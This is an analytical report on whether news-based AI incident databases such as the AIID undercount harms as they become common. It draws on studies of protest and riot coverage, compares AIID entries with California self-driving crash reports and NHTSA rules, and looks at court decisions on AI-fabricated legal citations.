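The idea is plausible, but the share of recalled cars that owners bring in for repair is not enough to test it, because that share also depends on how dangerous the defect sounds, how old the car is, whether the letter reaches its current owner and whether the dealer has the parts. A very large recall can include many older cars and use up the supply of parts, so a smaller share of owners may get the repair even if owners are no less willing. A fair test would compare owners who faced equally serious recalls but had received different numbers of earlier notices.

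Even if frequent recalls make owners less likely to respond to them, that would be only indirect evidence about reporting. Owners who respond to a recall get a free repair for a fault the carmaker has already found, while those who report a fault may be telling the carmaker something new, often with no immediate benefit to themselves. Someone who throws away every recall letter might still complain the first time their engine cuts out on a motorway.

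## News coverage: limited room for events of the same kind

Most AI harms in the public databases are there because a journalist wrote about them. Companies may keep quiet about more incidents than journalists pass over, but news coverage is the step most likely to get harder as a harm becomes common, because journalists look for the unusual. Unusualness is on the standard list of news values that journalism students learn, along with conflict, human drama and closeness to home, as Oliver and Maney (2000) note in *Political Processes and Local Newspaper Coverage of Protest Events*.

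A database can't make up for missing coverage by hiring more editors or improving its software, because both can only find stories that exist.

### Boredom and crowding

In 1972, the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, few people besides experts notice a problem. The public then discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution. In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost. Interest then declines as some people feel discouraged, some feel threatened by the prospect of change and others get bored, often while a newer issue is catching the public's attention (summarised in Simonpoli, 2023). In the last stage, the issue lingers with occasional revivals of interest, though the problem itself may be as bad as ever.

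Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) emphasize competition more. They treat public attention as scarce and argue that each place where people discuss problems, such as a newspaper, has a limited "carrying capacity". Problems compete for that space and need continual drama to keep it.

Journalists call the space available for news the "news hole". A broadcast has a fixed length, and the number of pages in a newspaper depends partly on how much advertising it has sold. So an event's chance of coverage depends partly on what else happened that day.

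Crowding alone keeps the number of stories level as a harm grows, whereas boredom can make it fall.

### The fixed-capacity case

Suppose news outlets together run at most *K* stories a month about one kind of event, each about a different event, and that *N* such events occur. If they cover everything they have room for, then:

coverage probability = 1 when *N* is no more than *K*, and *K* ÷ *N* when *N* is larger

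With room for 20 stories, the results are as follows.

| Events per month | Stories per month | Coverage probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% |

The count matches the number of events up to 20 a month, then stays at 20 however many more occur. Between 40 and 400 events, an analyst would be measuring only the outlets' capacity. If editors also cut the space from 20 stories to 12 while the harm rose tenfold, the count would fall by 40 per cent.

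Even if the number of stories stayed the same, the kind of events they covered might change. If editors have room for 20 stories and always pick the worst cases, they cover the worst half of 40 events but the worst twentieth of 400. Coverage would then make the typical case appear to be getting more serious, even if it wasn't.

Real outlets also write about the same event as each other, so 20 stories might add only three entries to the AIID.

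### Disasters during the Olympics

The best-known evidence that news stories compete for space comes from a study of natural disasters. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) examined about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002 to find out whether news coverage made the American government more likely to send relief. They could not simply compare disasters that were covered with those that were not, because a severe disaster attracts both reporters and aid.

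They therefore looked at disasters that coincided with other big stories, such as the Olympic Games or the O. J. Simpson trial. The Olympics don't affect how badly flood victims in another country need help, so if relief is less likely during the Games, the most plausible reason is that the Games pushed the flood out of the news.

According to Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, a disaster was 5 per cent less likely to receive relief during the Olympics than at other times. A disaster that struck when competing news was heaviest needed six times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one that struck when news was lightest. These figures measure relief, so they are only indirect evidence of the effect on coverage.

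This kind of crowding also does not depend on how common disasters are. The Olympics end after a few weeks, and coverage can recover. Competing news would make an incident count vary from month to month, but it would steadily lower the count only if the competition kept growing, as it might for an AI harm if other AI news keeps increasing.

### Protests in Washington and Madison

To measure coverage directly, researchers need a list of events that does not come from the news, such as police records of demonstrations. *Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared these records for Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and three television networks. The number of approved demonstrations rose from 1,209 to 1,856, according to *Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, a German article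 about the same two years. More than half of the protests had fewer than 25 participants, and journalists ignored most of them.

The best predictors of coverage were a demonstration's size and whether its subject was already in the news. In 1991, the Gulf War made coverage of related protests more likely. The German article describes the selection criteria as relatively stable between the two years, although the favoured subjects changed.

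The share of events covered can change even if the selection criteria stay the same. An editor who always picks the three largest protests of the week covers 30% of them when there are ten and 6% when there are fifty. Oliver and Maney, citing the Washington study, report a huge difference in the rate of coverage between the two years.

Oliver and Maney searched police and city records in Madison, the capital of Wisconsin, for rallies, marches, vigils and other protests from 1993 to 1996. They then looked for any mention of each one in the city's two daily newspapers. The last column of the table is the product of the first two figures.

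| Year | Protests in official records | Share covered | Protests in the newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 48 | 42% | about 20 |
| 1994 | 49 | 47% | about 23 |
| 1995 | 68 | 62% | about 42 |
| 1996 | 77 | 35% | about 27 |

Protest rose by 13 per cent in 1996, but someone relying on the newspapers would have thought it had fallen by more than a third.

But the growing number of protests was probably not the main cause. With room for 42 protests a year, the newspapers would have covered 55 per cent of the 77 in 1996. They covered 35 per cent, so the room for protests must have shrunk. Oliver and Maney suspect that the presidential election took much of the space, though their data included only one presidential election year.

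They did find signs of crowding within the four years. A protest was less likely to get coverage when more speeches, ceremonies, rallies and other public events took place within about two weeks of it. The pattern was weaker but still held when they left out April 1996, which was unusually busy. The odds of coverage were also about two-thirds lower when the state legislature was in session, other things being equal. Legislative sessions can't explain 1996, though, because the legislature sat on fewer days that year than in 1995.

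Large protests were the exception, like the serious drug reactions in Weber's study. Newspapers covered protests of 100 or more people at much the same rate every year, while their coverage of smaller protests varied.

### Riots in 1968 and 1969

The most direct test of whether an event loses coverage when there are more like it comes from American race riots. Myers and Caniglia (2004), in *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, checked which of 1,114 race-related civil disorders in 1968 and 1969 had appeared in the national press. A research centre at Brandeis University had compiled the list of disorders with the help of a clippings company whose staff read every daily newspaper in the United States. The *New York Times* covered 37.5 per cent of them, and the *Times* and the *Washington Post* together covered 44.7 per cent.

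For each disorder, they counted how many others had occurred in the previous two weeks. The average was about 33 and the maximum 181. They controlled for the severity of the disorder, its distance from New York, the day of the week and several other factors. The more disorders there had been, the less likely the *Times* was to cover the next one:

odds of coverage = *c* × (*M* + 1)^−0.23

Here *M* is the number of disorders in the previous two weeks, and *c* stands for everything else about the event. The odds are the probability of coverage divided by the probability of no coverage.

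Under the formula, a disorder with a 50 per cent chance of coverage after nine others in two weeks would have a 37 per cent chance after 99 others. The fixed-capacity rule would have cut the chance to 5 per cent. Even at the upper end of the estimate's margin of error, the chance would be about 27 per cent. A tenfold rise in rioting would therefore have led the *Times* to report about seven times as many riots. That implies a reporting elasticity of roughly 0.13, a little below what Levitt found for robbery.

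There are a few reasons to think that the elasticity could be higher for other harms:

- Race relations were among the biggest stories in the country at the time, so editors had reason to make room. They may be less generous with a duller subject.
- The list itself comes from newspapers. If local papers also skipped more disorders in busy weeks, the true fall in coverage was larger than the one Myers and Caniglia measured.
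- Two years may be too short for boredom to set in.

The timing of the effect suggests crowding rather than boredom. Myers and Caniglia tested periods from three days to eight weeks, and disorders more than two weeks old made no difference. In the weather study, by contrast, temperatures from several years earlier still affected what people found worth mentioning.

Here too, severe events were much more likely to be covered. The *Times* reported 85 per cent of the disorders in which someone died, but only 32 per cent of those with fewer than ten injuries. It still missed some very serious ones, including a riot in Cincinnati in April 1968 that left two people dead and led to nearly 300 arrests. The same month, it covered a student occupation at Columbia University, in New York, in which nobody died.

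### Harms that spread to places with fewer reporters

Distance may explain part of that contrast. A disorder near New York had almost a 60 per cent chance of appearing in the *Times*, compared with less than 20 per cent for one on the west coast. The gap can be much wider between countries. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy* cites Eisensee and Strömberg's estimate that an African disaster would have to kill 45 times as many people as a European one to get the same attention from American television news.

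Such a bias distorts a trend only if the harms change location, as they may when a new harm begins where there are many reporters and spreads to where there are few. Suppose that journalists cover 60 per cent of cases in one region and 20 per cent in another. If all 100 cases occur in the first region, 60 make the news. If there are later 100 cases in the first region and 300 in the second, 120 make the news. The number of cases has quadrupled but the number reported has only doubled, even though no editor has changed their habits or run out of space.

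Coverage can also become less likely when a harm takes new forms. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires attracted more foreign coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. If a harm grows mostly in its less dramatic forms, the average chance of coverage will fall.

### When one story leads to more

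Coverage can also become more likely as events multiply. In Madison, the number of protests rose by 42 per cent between 1993 and 1995, while the number reported in newspapers roughly doubled. New Republican majorities had proposed cuts to welfare programmes, which led to protests and made those protests newsworthy. Coverage of protests about the environment and abortion rose too, and Oliver and Maney wonder whether the wave of political protest had made journalists more alert to protests in general.

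That fits McCarthy and colleagues' finding that attention to an issue makes coverage of related protests more likely. A shocking first case of an AI harm could also make coverage of related cases more likely, as publicity about chatbots and self-harm seems to have done.

Anecdotes about mass shootings in the United States conflict on whether repeated events receive less coverage. TheWrap's *Mass Shootings and Media* says coverage of a shooting in Minneapolis in August 2025, which killed two children and injured 18 other people, had begun to dwindle by that night, and attributes this to numbness and a crowded news cycle. But after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, articles mentioned gun control 2.5 times as often over three months as they had after earlier mass shootings, according to The Trace (2018), a news site that covers gun violence. Students had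 started a national campaign, which gave reporters something new to write about. That figure measures interest in gun control, though, and the next shooting could still have received less coverage than before.

A more systematic study, *The Newsworthiness of Mass Public Shootings* (2021), counted Associated Press stories about shootings from 2000 to 2019 that killed at least four victims. Shootings received more coverage if they had many casualties, took place in schools, government buildings or houses of worship, or involved terrorism. These differences complicate any comparison over time, since one year's shootings may get fewer stories each than another's because fewer of them happened in schools.

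Capacity can also grow. Local newspapers reported all 1,114 of the disorders on the Brandeis list, including 616 that appeared in neither the *Times* nor the *Post*. An AI database that draws on local outlets can likewise find cases that the national press has no room for, as the AIID did when its editor searched the Kosovan press. Maratea found in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* that blogs had a larger carrying capacity than traditional outlets. Websites have no page limit, but someone still has to write each story, and unpaid writers can lose interest too.

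Reviewers of this research disagree about how far to trust newspaper data. *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues, 2004) is fairly optimistic, noting that several studies found newspapers' selection of events to be stable over time, and that even a 5 per cent sample of events would be fine if it were representative. *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* (Ortiz, Myers and colleagues, 2005) argues that the biases vary too much between outlets, places and periods to correct reliably.

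Earl and colleagues' point about samples holds for questions about what kinds of events occur, but measuring growth also requires the share of events that the news covers to stay constant.

### One article about 400 events

When individual cases stop making news, a journalist may write about the trend instead. Researchers who study news call a story "episodic" if it focuses on one event and "thematic" if it focuses on the wider problem. Smith, McCarthy and colleagues (2001), in *From Protest to Agenda-Building*, sorted 635 reports of Washington protests this way. They classed 34 per cent as mainly episodic, 24 per cent as mainly thematic and 41 per cent as a mixture. About two-thirds of the articles and broadcasts mentioned more than one protest.

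Smith and colleagues made a separate record for each protest an article described. This works when a story identifies each event, but many trend stories give only a total.

Newspapers might run 20 reports a month about victims of some AI-assisted fraud, then lose interest in single cases. If they instead published one long article with the month's total of 400 complaints to police and the stories of two victims, readers would have a much better idea of the size of the problem. But the AIID leaves out such totals, so its monthly count would drop from 20 to two. The AIM's software might treat the whole article as one event.

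A database that logs only discrete events would therefore show a 90 per cent fall in the month when the press first reported the true scale of the fraud. Adding a field for the number of events each report covers, like the one in the FDA's device database, could preserve the total. Analysts would then have to avoid counting victims twice, since some of the 400 may already have their own entries.

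## Self-driving cars: news-based counts against mandatory crash reports

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must tell the state within ten days about any collision that causes damage, injury or death. They must do this even if no journalist covers the collision, which gives researchers a better independent record for checking the AIID's news-based entries than they have for any other AI harm.

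California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes the reports as a dated list and had received 915 of them by 9 January 2026. The list shows 8 collisions in 2015, 29 in 2017 and 105 in 2019. The annual total fell to 44 in 2020, during the pandemic, then rose to 150 in 2022, fell to 102 in 2024 and rose to 137 in 2025. Most of these crashes would have little news value. Between 2018 and 2022, 58 per cent were rear-end collisions, according to research cited in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

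### Two counts that barely move together

Abraham and colleagues found 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the AIID between July 2014 and February 2025, described in 565 articles and other reports. They compared the monthly number of incidents with California's collision reports over 85 months, starting in January 2019. The AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month and California had 0 to 22.

The correlation between AIID incidents and collisions was 0.123. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two counts rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. News stories can lag behind crashes, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation, with AIID incidents trailing collisions by two months, was only 0.199, which is not statistically significant.

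They also sorted each month into one of their six phases, such as "rapid expansion", using first the AIID data and then the California data. The two versions agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the improvement on chance that was possible:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

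A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Software that looks for lasting shifts in the average level found three such shifts in the AIID series and five in California's, and only two of them fell in the same month.

The records diverged after October 2023, when a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet along a San Francisco street. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and the company stopped operating. Cruise's collision reports fell from six to eight a month to almost none, but AIID incidents were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a burst of media coverage, although it was well within the range of chance.

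The researchers learned more from reading the entries than from counting them. Using AIID reports alone, they identified three turning points for self-driving in California: the database's earliest Waymo incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and Cruise's exit in 2023. The first date is too late to mark the start of the risk, because the state's list includes eight collisions in 2015, all reported by Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo. Finding these turning points was also a fairly easy test, since the researchers already knew the industry's history.

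### How bad is a correlation of 0.12?

The AIID count is a poor guide to monthly collisions in California, but the statistics make it look somewhat worse than it is.

If the AIID had captured a random 8 per cent of California's collisions every month, the correlation between its monthly counts and the state's would still have been only about 0.4, given how much the state's totals vary. The AIID would have had fewer than one entry in a typical month, so which months had any would have been largely a matter of chance. The measured correlation is even lower than 0.4, so the entries probably aren't a steady sample of collisions.

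The AIID and the California data could have agreed on the phase in at most 46 per cent of months. The AIID had no incidents in the other 54 per cent, which put those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", and the California data never fell into that phase. In the 39 months when the AIID had at least one incident, the phases matched 13 times.

There are problems with the data too. The AIID incidents are not limited to California, and some have little to do with self-driving. One concerns the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another allegations that Tesla misrepresented what its driver-assistance software could do. The dates are inconsistent. Abraham and colleagues say the comparison ends in February 2025, which would make it 74 months long rather than 85. Both the 85 months and the 793 collision reports they counted would fit a period ending in January 2026. Their AIID series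 stops eleven months before that, and if they filled the gap with zeros, the correlation would probably be too low.

More importantly, a low correlation does not show that the reporting probability fell. Correlation measures whether two counts rise and fall together, regardless of their levels. If coverage were erratic from month to month but captured the same share of collisions every year, the correlation would be low but the long-run trend would be accurate. The correlation could also stay high while the share shrank steadily, if busy months still produced more stories than quiet ones.

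### Did the news catch a smaller share of collisions?

To find out, we need the number of AIID incidents per reported collision over time. Abraham and colleagues give one subtotal that allows a rough calculation. They counted 39 AIID incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, the four years for which they had mileage data, which leaves 36 for the rest of their study period.

| Period | Collisions on California's list | Collisions per month | AIID incidents | AIID incidents per 100 collisions |
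|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to November 2024 | 491 | 10.2 | 39 | 7.9 |
| All other months, July 2014 to February 2025 | 307 | 3.8 | 36 | 11.7 |

When collisions were 2.7 times as frequent, the AIID recorded about a third fewer incidents per collision. That implies a reporting elasticity of 0.4, which is higher than the estimates for robbery and for riots in the *New York Times*, but well below the level at which the number of recorded incidents would start to fall as collisions rose.

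I would not put much weight on this figure, to use the phrase of any cautious statistician.

With so few incidents, a gap this large would turn up about one time in ten even if the share had never changed. The second row also combines the early years with three months from the winter of 2024–25. Those months had at most 12 AIID incidents, so the rate for the early years alone was between 9 and 13 per 100 collisions. The AIID covers the whole world, so some early entries describe events elsewhere, including the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona.

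A proper test would match individual AIID entries to individual collisions in California, then calculate the share of each year's collisions that have an entry. It would also compare crashes of similar severity, because a growing number of scratched bumpers would lower the share even if journalists' interest stayed the same. Much of the material is public, and *An Augmented Dataset of Autonomous Vehicle Collisions in California* covers every reported collision from 2019 to 2024 in sortable form. But the AIID has only about ten self-driving incidents a year, and chance alone would move that number up or down by about three. The test could detect a collapse in coverage, but it would probably miss a fall of a third from one year to the next.

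If journalists had begun to skip minor crashes, the remaining entries should be more severe on average. Abraham and colleagues found a slight upward trend when they gave severe incidents more weight, while the unweighted count was flat. But the trend was not quite significant, and only three incidents were rated above "minor", including the Waze case. The ratings also measured an incident's impact on national security, so even known fatal crashes did not receive the top score.

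### Which miles to divide by

California also collects mileage, which should make it possible to account for how much the cars drive. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of AIID incidents stayed roughly flat. Incidents per million miles declined, though not significantly, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that the incidents are explained by more driving rather than increasing danger.

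Their figure of 23.4 million miles covers only testing. In the last of those four years, test mileage fell by more than half to about 4.5 million, according to CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025). But Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, was carrying paying passengers under a separate "deployment" permit, so self-driving overall had not halved. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. If those miles were included, the decline in incidents per mile would probably be much steeper.

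The choice of incident count matters just as much. Abraham and colleagues calculate 1.67 AIID incidents per million miles and compare this, with a caveat, to about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. California's list gives 21 collisions per million test miles for the same months. That rate is too high for a fair comparison with human drivers, since it includes scrapes that no human driver would report to the police and some crashes that happened outside testing. But using the AIID figure as a crash rate would leave out more than nine-tenths of the reported collisions.

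### A smaller share of a growing total

TIME reported in January 2026 that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often in AI incident reports before 2023, and that deepfake video has since overtaken them. This change does not by itself show that journalists lost interest in car crashes.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks shifts of this kind. It sorts the stories in the AIM into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds increasing, intermittent and declining patterns of coverage. These patterns describe each theme's share of the coverage, not its number of stories.

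A theme's share of incidents falls whenever its count grows more slowly than the total. The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, an increase of 55 per cent. If 30 of the 2024 incidents and 36 of the 2025 incidents had involved self-driving cars, their number would have risen by a fifth, but their share would have dropped from 13 to 10 per cent. To keep its share, the category would have needed 47 incidents in 2025.

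A declining share of reported incidents may only mean that other harms are growing faster. TIME reports that incidents of malicious use, especially scams and disinformation, have increased eightfold since 2022, which would reduce the share of almost any other harm. The share can also decline because the harm itself has become less common. California's collision reports fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, so journalists would have written fewer stories about collisions even if they had covered the same proportion of them.

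The same caution applies to AI incidents as a whole. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference talk by the OECD's team about the AIM, reported that incidents are rising but their share of all AI-related news events is stable. Elsewhere the OECD has described the share as shrinking, so the trend may depend on the period.

### Journalists moved on from robots, but not from cars

Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), three students at George Washington University, studied how the subjects of AIID reports changed over time. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, they used software to place reports with similar wording close together on a map, then compared maps for different years.

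In 2015 and 2016, the main subject was racism and sexism in search results, and other clusters of reports covered robots and self-driving cars. Reports of robot accidents then became less common. By 2019, attention had shifted to systems that affected more people, such as software that predicts where crime will occur. From 2023, much of the reporting was about ChatGPT and other generative AI. The database received fewer reports in 2022, but the students attribute the drop to a problem with data collection.

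Reports on self-driving cars kept growing rapidly after 2018 and formed a clear cluster in every period, which suggests that newer subjects didn't push the cars out of the news altogether. The share of crashes that journalists covered could still have fallen, because the maps show articles rather than incidents, and the AIID has more than seven articles for each self-driving incident. A few notorious crashes could keep the cluster large while most others went unreported. Journalists may be more likely to have lost interest in robots, but Chen and colleagues had no independent count of robot accidents to compare with the coverage.

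### Federal rules now leave out some minor crashes

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes nationwide. Its order covers fully automated cars and cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

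NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June. It explains the changes in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026):

- Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated cars, they must also report any crash after which a vehicle needs towing.
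- They report other crashes of fully automated cars monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they report only if the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved.
- Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information, and a company with no crashes no longer has to file a report saying so.

The order therefore still covers many minor crashes, but it leaves out those in which another vehicle hits the automated car, often while the car is stopped, and does little damage. This could be a large group, given how many of California's collisions were rear-end ones. NHTSA says that such "fender bender" reports are less likely to lead to action and that dropping them frees staff for more serious crashes. The FDA gave much the same reason for its summaries of familiar device faults, but NHTSA published its exemption,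 with a date and a dollar threshold.

Counts of federal reports that span June 2025 combine two different measures. The number of reports could fall with no change in safety, partly because duplicates have disappeared. NHTSA keeps the older data files in a separate archive, and files since the amendment use different fields. For fully automated cars, an analyst can get a more consistent series by removing duplicates and counting only crashes serious enough to be reportable under both the old and new rules, such as those in which an air bag inflated.

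Reported crashes have not obviously fallen under the narrower rule. Companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly, probably far more than in a typical earlier year. Growth in driving seems to have outweighed the loss of minor crashes from the count. Because those crashes are missing, the recorded growth may be too low.

In May 2026, NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it planned to turn it into a permanent regulation. It refused requests to collect total mileage because the order is meant to find defects, not compare companies. It also kept the 30-second rule, partly because changing it could make trends harder to compare.

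### California's list was incomplete too

Federal reports list 1,352 crashes in California since 2021, while the DMV lists 596 from July 2021 to December 2025. The federal figure covers about five more months, but at the recent national rate, all the crashes in the country over five months would make up only about half of the gap.

The most likely reason is that, until April 2026, companies had to send the DMV crash reports only for vehicles they were testing, not for those operating under a deployment permit. The State Assembly's paper says companies reported other crashes anyway, but the gap suggests they did not report all of them. The list has no entry dated 2 October 2023, the day a Cruise car dragged the pedestrian, although the report may be there under another date.

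The "mandatory" record may therefore also have captured a shrinking share of crashes as Waymo moved from testing to paid service. If so, crashes increased faster than the record shows, and the share that reached the AIID fell by more than the rough calculation suggests.

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that expand collision reporting and require companies to report miles travelled (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The state now counts crashes regardless of which permit a company holds. Its crash total will probably jump as the rules take effect, much as reported Lyme disease cases did in 2022, but the jump will be weak evidence that the cars have become more dangerous.

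The rules also cover robotaxis that stop in a traffic lane and stay there until a person moves them. Such stops had become common, but the DMV knew of them only from social media and the news. San Francisco's transport authority knew of some from emergency calls, and it warned in 2023 that these were probably a fraction of the total. Many of the stops happened late at night with few people around, and many witnesses would not think to call 911 about a stopped car. Companies must now report each stop, including how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

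## Invented court citations and deepfake scams: AI harms that became routine

When a judge catches someone citing a case that does not exist, the judge often says so in a written decision. The decision stays on file whether or not journalists report it, so researchers can compare these records with news coverage, as they can for self-driving crashes.

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, two lawyers in a Manhattan federal court filed a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Since then, courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions about material invented by AI, most of them involving people without a lawyer.

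### A count built from court decisions

That total comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, who began a public database of such decisions in April 2025. He generally includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material.

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
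| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Better searching may explain some of this growth, but eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that it probably doesn't explain much, because it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that about 90 per cent of the 712 decisions listed at the end of 2025 were from that year.

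But Charlotin's methods may favour new decisions. He relies partly on referrals, and people are more likely to send in a new ruling than one from two years ago. Of the 50 latest entries in early May 2026, 15 credit an outside source, and 11 of those credit the same person. If that person lost interest, the count could drop noticeably.

### Why the count fell in 2026

The database keeps growing, but the number of new decisions has started to fall. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with only 117 so far in the fourth. The decline is easy to miss in a running total, which can only go up. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), for example, cites the database's October total as evidence that "the cases keep growing".

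Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Tests of older models partly support that explanation. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than the early GPT-4o models, hallucinating 6.57 per cent of its citations. Newer models may have improved, and many people use paid tools that the test did not cover.

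If better models are the reason, they must have improved faster than use grew. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed this year in two Californian counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 per cent of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

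Late additions could account for some of the fall. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin has therefore added about 230 older decisions since then, increasing the total for those years by a third. The third quarter of 2026 would need only 86 more cases to match the first, although the first quarter's total may also grow.

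Judges may also have become less inclined to discuss invented citations. Bloomberg Government reports that they complain about being distracted from the merits of their cases. Over nine days in late April 2026, the database listed 28 decisions about people representing themselves, of whom sixteen received a warning and six faced no recorded penalty. A judge who wants to save time could ignore a fake citation or dismiss it in half a sentence, and Charlotin's rules would then exclude the case. The quarterly totals would look the same whether judges had stopped discussing fake citations or people had stopped filing them.

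The decline may not be happening everywhere. The barrister Lee reports that a British tracker of confirmed and suspected cases listed 76 in early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). These are also running totals, but 24 additions in eight weeks would be unexpected if the problem were disappearing.

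### Filings that no judge notices

Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered, and that invented citations are not a major problem. The database alone cannot support that conclusion, because it omits fake citations that no court noticed. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that nobody knows how many filings written with AI went unchallenged.

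A fake citation enters the database only if someone catches it and the court then writes about it. Cases that settle before then may never be recorded. American federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. If one in 200 contained an undetected fake, there would be more than 3,000 such cases, more than Charlotin has found worldwide. That rate is only illustrative, but it shows that a count of detected cases is a poor measure of the total.

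Detection may also be getting harder. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones, which can take longer to check. The remaining errors may be subtler. When the researchers had GPT-5 check citations using search tools, it caught every nonexistent case, but only 84 per cent of citations that misrepresented a real case and 18 per cent of wrong page references. If models stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, courts will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

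### Three entries for about 260 decisions

The AIID has recorded very few of these cases. Atherton lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025, of which three concern AI errors in court documents. If Charlotin's database grew evenly between June and December, it added about 260 decisions in the same three months, or roughly 90 for each court-document entry in the AIID.

The share may have been higher when such cases were rarer. Atherton lists 94 new entries for February and March 2025, one of them about invented citations. The number of court decisions in those two months is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports two or three a month before Charlotin started counting, but the 149 cases he had found by June suggest closer to 15 a month in early 2025.

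| Period | Court decisions | AIID entries | Decisions per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | about 5 to 30 | 1 | 5 to 30 |
| August–October 2025 | about 260 | 3 | about 90 |

Decisions per month rose roughly 6- to 35-fold while AIID entries per month doubled, so the share of decisions with an entry fell by a factor of about 3 to 17. This implies a reporting elasticity between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with about 0.4 in the rough calculation for self-driving cars. One extra entry in either period would change this result considerably, so this result is much weaker evidence than the low share itself. A better comparison would match each AIID entry to a decision, year by year since 2023. Researchers could do the same with the OECD's AIM after removing its duplicates.

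The subjects of the four entries are perhaps more revealing than their number. The one from early 2025 concerns lawyers who were suing Walmart. The three from the autumn all have something more unusual about them:

- A senior barrister apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, after invented citations delayed a murder case.
- A judge disqualified lawyers from litigation over Alabama's prisons.
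- Two American federal judges admitted that AI tools had produced errors in their own courts' documents.

None of the four entries is about an ordinary person without a lawyer, yet Vaquill found that such people account for 59 per cent (885 of 1,492) of the American cases in Charlotin's database. This is consistent with fake citations now making the news only when something else about the case is unusual. But lawyers may always have attracted more coverage because they are supposed to know better.

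### Deepfakes: a lasting step up

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Nothing like a court record exists for them, so Abraham and colleagues tried to correct the news-based count statistically. They found 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025, covered by 1,114 articles and other reports. The monthly number stayed near zero until the end of 2022 and then surged.

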